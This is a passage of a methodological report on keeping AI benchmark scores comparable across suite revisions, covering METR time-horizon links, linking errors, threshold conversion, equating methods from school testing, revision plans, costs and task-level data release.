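Moses explains that standard errors in school testing usually count the error from sampling test-takers but not the error from choosing questions, which are treated as fixed. NCME's *Recent Scaling, Linking, & Equating Related Publications 2010–2022* (2022) summarizes a study by Michaelides, who estimated the error from choosing questions for a US state's test. It was small compared with the other errors in one pupil's score, but it could become the largest error in a large group's average, because testing more pupils doesn't reduce it. A link between AI suites is more like the group average, since an error in the link shifts every converted score together.

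The number and range of models matter most when a developer wants to know whether a new version stretches the scale. Costa fitted a line to seven models that METR measured on both its suites and got a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. This is a little below the 1.27 calculated earlier, probably because Costa used figures from August, after METR's correction had lowered recent models' horizons. Costa calculates that a developer can reliably detect a stretch of about 25% with seven models, but would need about 31 to detect one of 10%. The number needed also depends on how widely the models vary in ability, since doubling their spread makes the slope as precise as quadrupling their number would.

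The choice of method can also change scores. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% time horizons by 10–15%. If an evaluator makes the same choice for both versions, much of its effect cancels out in the link.

### Testing whether a revision mattered

People often check whether a revision changed a score by looking at whether the two confidence intervals overlap. This is the wrong test when the versions share tasks, because an unusually easy or hard shared task affects both scores in the same way. The variance of the difference between two scores is

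$$\text{Var}(S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}) = \text{Var}(S_{\text{new}}) + \text{Var}(S_{\text{old}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(S_{\text{new}}, S_{\text{old}})$$

and the overlap test ignores the last term.

Suppose a developer replaces 10 of a suite's 40 tasks and a model's score falls from 56% to 44%. The model's stored results on the other 30 tasks count equally in both scores, so the whole difference comes from the 10 removed tasks and the 10 added ones. The difference therefore has a standard error of about 5.6 points, compared with about 11 if the two versions shared no tasks. The 12-point fall is more than twice its standard error, so the new tasks are probably harder for this model than the ones they replaced, even though each score has a standard error of about 8 points and the two intervals overlap heavily.

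The same reasoning applies to METR's two doubling times, 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. On a logarithmic scale, they differ by 1.4 standard errors if their errors are independent, 2.0 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 3.1 if the correlation is 0.8. METR hasn't published the correlation, but anyone could estimate it from the data METR released for both suites. They would repeatedly draw tasks at random, recalculate both doubling times from the same draw, and record the difference.

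The wide intervals still matter to a forecaster who wants to predict performance on real work instead of on METR's suite.

### From a linking error to a threshold date

If a model's ability rises at a steady rate, an error in a link's shift moves the predicted threshold date by

$$\text{error in date} = \frac{\text{linking error}}{\text{rate of progress}}$$

If progress is 0.1 units a month, a linking error of 0.3 units moves the forecast date by 3 months. If 0.3 units is the standard error, linking error alone gives the date a 95% interval of about 6 months either way. If progress is half as fast, both figures double.

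Errors accumulate when a developer converts scores through several versions. Four independent links with a standard error of 0.3 each have a combined standard error of 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, or 6 months. But if the developer keeps its hardest anchors at every revision, or links through the same few models each time, the errors could all go in the same direction. In the worst case, the combined standard error would be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, or 12 months.

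A developer can shorten the chain by running the same model on versions 1 and 5, if it still scores in the middle of the range on both. This gives a direct link with one error instead of four. Examiners also link a new form to several old ones. According to Moses, from 1994 to 2016 the makers of the SAT linked each new form to four earlier ones, which made the results less dependent on any single link and helped to reveal faulty links. If links through two old versions give shifts of 0.6 and 1.2, at least one is probably wrong, and the developer can investigate before publishing. A developer can also calibrate all the versions together. In a study that NCME summarizes, this gave the most stable scale, while the errors from separate links grew with the number of steps.

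Forecasters who simulate many possible futures should draw the linking error once per simulation and apply it to every converted score. If they instead draw a separate error for each of nine converted models, the errors will largely cancel when the scores are averaged, and a shared error of 0.3 will appear to be only 0.1.

An error in a link's slope, by contrast, grows with the distance to the threshold. Three doublings of METR's time horizon take 495 days at 165 days each and 393 days at 131 days each, a difference of more than three months. Over seven doublings, the difference is nearly eight months.

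Some forecasts reach that far. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of how coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend to horizons of a working day, week, month and year. A working year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The paper's date ranges come from resampling the models 10,000 times and, as it states, leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, so they are too narrow as ranges for the date itself. The analysis also sensibly omits models above the 16-hour limit, but this could flatten the trend slightly, because a model near the limit is included only if its estimate happens to come out low.

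For the strongest models, linking error can be small compared with the error in the score itself. Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that range corresponds to about 16 months of progress. Longer tasks would help someone judge how far that model is from a threshold, but a better link would hardly help.

### Converting the threshold as well as the scores

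A developer that set a warning level on the old version has to convert it when the suite changes. In the earlier example with five common models, the new version halved every model's odds of success, so a warning level of 70% on the old version corresponds to 54% on the new one. If the level stays at 70%, the developer won't react until a model would have scored 82% on the old version.

The converted level also has an error. With a standard error of 0.3 in log-odds, the 54% could plausibly be 46% or 61%. If missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, the developer should use a level near the lower end of that range. It could also ask experts to set a new level directly on the new version. Checking whether today's model has crossed that level would then involve no linking error, but a forecast based on older models' scores would still need the link.

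The range of scores behind the link limits which levels a developer can convert. For a straight-line link, the standard error at an old score *x* is about

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where *n* is the number of common models, *x<sub>i</sub>* are their old scores and *s* is the typical distance of their new scores from the line. The second term grows as *x* moves away from the common models' average.

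With the seven pairs of METR horizons from January 2026, a threshold of 90 minutes on the old suite converts to 101 minutes on the new one, with a 95% range of 77 to 133 minutes. A threshold of 8 hours converts to about 14 hours, with a range of 9 to 23 hours. That second range is too narrow, because it assumes that the fitted line stays straight up to 8 hours, and the strongest of the seven models had an old horizon of under 5 hours. Its upper end is also above 16 hours, where the new suite can't measure reliably. The developer should therefore set a new threshold instead of converting the 8-hour one.

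### Which methods work with few test-takers

Benton and Carroll ran the largest comparison of equating methods so far, testing 69 of them on data from 1,000 real school examinations. They split each exam into two forms with some questions in common and divided the candidates into two groups. They applied each method to a sample of 50 to 2,000 candidates per form, then compared the resulting score conversion with one calculated from everyone who had taken the exam. They also varied the number of shared questions and the difference in ability between the groups, which gave 60 combinations of conditions.

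This table shows the best method's average error, as a percentage of full marks, when shared questions made up a quarter of each form. The medium and large gaps in ability averaged about 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations.

| Candidates per form | Groups of equal ability | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.08 (odds transform) | 2.55 (odds transform) | 2.86 (Rasch) |
| 100 | 1.65 (odds transform) | 2.07 (Rasch) | 2.47 (Rasch) |
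| 500 | 0.87 (smoothed equipercentile) | 1.18 (two-parameter IRT) | 1.73 (two-parameter IRT) |
| 2,000 | 0.44 (smoothed equipercentile) | 0.81 (two-parameter IRT) | 1.40 (two-parameter IRT) |

Simple methods did best with few candidates. Benton and Carroll's odds-transform method, which they developed for this study, is closely related to the formula used earlier for common models. It converts zero to zero, full marks to full marks, and the average on one form to the average on the other. The more flexible IRT models were among the best with 500 or more candidates, but they sometimes produced very large errors with 50 or 100.

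The choice among good methods mattered little, as the top three usually differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. But each of 47 of the 69 methods was beaten by a particular other method in all 60 combinations. One of the 47 was leaving the scores unconverted, which 38 methods beat every time. Benton and Carroll say that leaving scores unconverted might do better if examiners have independent reasons to expect two forms to be similarly difficult.

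When the groups differed greatly in ability, many of the classical methods were also biased. They didn't fully adjust for the stronger group's ability, so they underestimated the difficulty of its form. If a developer's new models are much stronger than its old ones, the same bias would make the new version look too easy and understate the new models' progress. Rasch and other IRT methods had much less of this bias.

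### What changes with ten models

The exam forms averaged 17 to 20 questions, similar in size to many agent suites, but unlike most AI suites, these exams had questions worth several marks. The test-takers are a bigger difference. Nobody has tested these methods in the same way on ten AI models, and the errors in the table can't simply be extrapolated from 50 candidates to ten.

AI developers have one advantage because they can run the same models on both versions. If changing versions shifts every model's score by nearly the same amount, ten models can give a better link than 50 candidates per form.

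Other differences make the problem harder. Benton and Carroll drew their candidates at random from thousands, so a method's errors tended to shrink as the sample grew, but ten models from three companies aren't a random sample. Their two forms also came from random halves of one exam, while AI developers revise their suites to make them harder or to cover new skills. Finally, a developer has no equivalent of the full set of candidates to measure its error against.

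Simple methods should still be preferable, because the reason for preferring them gets stronger with fewer test-takers. With ten models, a developer could use the odds transform with a fixed ratio or, if the developer also has results for individual tasks, the Rasch model. The developer could then compare the link's error with the size of the correction. If a minor repair seems to have changed scores by 1 point and the link has a standard error of 3 points, applying the correction adds more error than it removes. In that case, the developer can report the unconverted scores and mention the possible change.

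Information from earlier revisions can help too, but only if the new revision resembles them. In another study in the NCME list, Kim, Livingston and Lewis combined links based on 50 or fewer test-takers with the results of earlier links. This improved the link for a form about as difficult as the one it replaced, but made it worse for a much harder form. AI developers' new versions are usually much harder than the ones they replace.

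### A plan for each revision

Most of the work to keep a series of scores comparable has to happen before or during a revision, because the old models may no longer be available afterwards.

| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Before the revision | Reserves anchor tasks that match the suite's mix of skills, and writes down what would count as a series break |
| During the revision | Gives the version a new number and each repaired task a new identifier, and logs every change to tasks, graders, scoring and harness |
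| At the next release | Runs at least one model, and preferably several of different strength, on both versions |
| In the system card | Publishes task-level results and the conversion, with its standard error and the range of scores it covers |
| After the release | Keeps a few models and a working harness for each |

The version number should change whenever the same answers could get a different score, even if the tasks stay the same. METR's March 2026 correction would have needed a new number under this rule. A change log lets a reader see whether the developer can remove the effect of a change exactly, by regrading stored answers, or has to estimate it.

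Reporting one model's scores on both versions is the most useful step. Even one model shows roughly how far the scores moved, but three or four are much better because they can also show whether the scale stretched. They should come from more than one developer if people will use the link for other companies' models. Open-weight models are useful because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded the weights. Costa recommends a fixed panel of them for repeated testing, but found that none of the 35 open-weight models in an August 2026 sample had a METR time horizon.

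A published conversion can be short. For the invented suite with five common models, a system card could state that the new version halves the odds of success, with a standard error of 0.3 in log-odds, and that the conversion applies to old scores between 20% and 80%. It should also name the models and report how much the result changes when each is left out in turn.

The developer should decide on the criteria for a series break before it sees the new scores, or it will be tempted to keep whichever link looks better. It could declare a break if no common model scores between 10% and 90% on both versions, if fewer than ten anchors pass the tests for drift, or if the standard error of the link is too large for the comparisons people will make. These cutoffs are a matter of judgement, and the acceptable standard error depends on the comparison. If progress is 0.1 units a month and a model is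 released every three months, a linking error of 0.3 units is as large as the expected gain between two releases. The link then can't show whether the latest model improved, but it can still show most of a year's progress.

Forecasters need to publish similar details. Costa proposes that a dated forecast state its target, the versions and links it uses, the exact models and harness, and how many of its sources are independent. In Costa's sample, 73% of the quantitative results came from METR's current suite, so an error in that suite would affect most forecasts at once. Costa also asks for a test on past data, with the forecasting method fixed in advance. *The Customer Is the Builder* includes a simple version of this test, which fits the trend to earlier models and compares its predictions with the results of later models.

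### What the plan costs

Linking is cheap if the developer reuses stored results. Suppose the developer adds ten tasks to a suite, keeps 35 unchanged and uses four old models for the link. Running each model eight times on each new task takes 320 runs. At about $36 a run, which is what Claude Opus 4.1 cost on SWE-bench Verified, those runs would cost roughly $11,500. Rerunning all 45 tasks would cost about $52,000. Long agent tasks can cost far more, and if the harness changes, the developer has to rerun every task.

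Reserved anchors also become less useful over time, as their solutions leak and the strongest models solve them all. A developer can replace them gradually. With 28 anchors and seven replacements at each revision, any two consecutive versions share 21 anchors, and each anchor stays for four versions. Twenty-eight anchors are a large share of a 40-task suite, so a developer of a small suite may prefer to run the anchors separately, without counting them in the score. Every model then needs extra runs, on tasks that may no longer provide much information about the strongest models.

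### The case for releasing task-level data

Many of these checks need results for individual tasks, which developers rarely publish. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish them by default, wherever law and ethics allow. It asks for the content of each task, the test conditions, the models' responses and the scores. The paper points out that evaluators already produce all of this when they run a test, but usually discard it after calculating the total.

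OpenEval was built to show that the proposal is practical. It contains over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. Its format stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received and records how the tester configured the model, so someone linking two versions could check whether a supposedly unchanged task stayed the same.

One of the paper's examples is a set of 1,000 questions about animals that fear one another, meant to test deduction. When the researchers grouped questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, the groups matched the correct answers almost perfectly. Nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and all those with the answer "sheep" fell into another. Scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animal a model tends to name. A developer that happened to choose most of its anchors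 from one group would get a misleading link, and could discover this only from the results for individual questions, because total scores would hide it.

The main objection to publishing test questions is that they end up in training data. The paper replies that openness also helps developers filter out test questions and helps outsiders detect leaks, and that evaluators can hold some questions back, restrict access to verified users or delay publication. This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary benchmarks but weaker for anchors, which have to stay unfamiliar to models for as long as they connect versions. A developer could publish each hacking anchor after retiring it, unless the task reveals a flaw that people can still exploit.

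Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after a test is retired, so delaying release doesn't solve the problem for biology. Developers can still release a table of passes and failures under permanent task numbers, which is enough to calculate most links. The table should avoid descriptive labels, because a list of the dangerous steps a model succeeds at could help someone misuse the model.

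The other objection in the paper is the extra work, which the paper describes as manageable because stored results can be released without rerunning a model. That seems right for a developer with one suite of 40 tasks. Running each task eight times on each of ten models produces only 3,200 results, which fit in a small spreadsheet.
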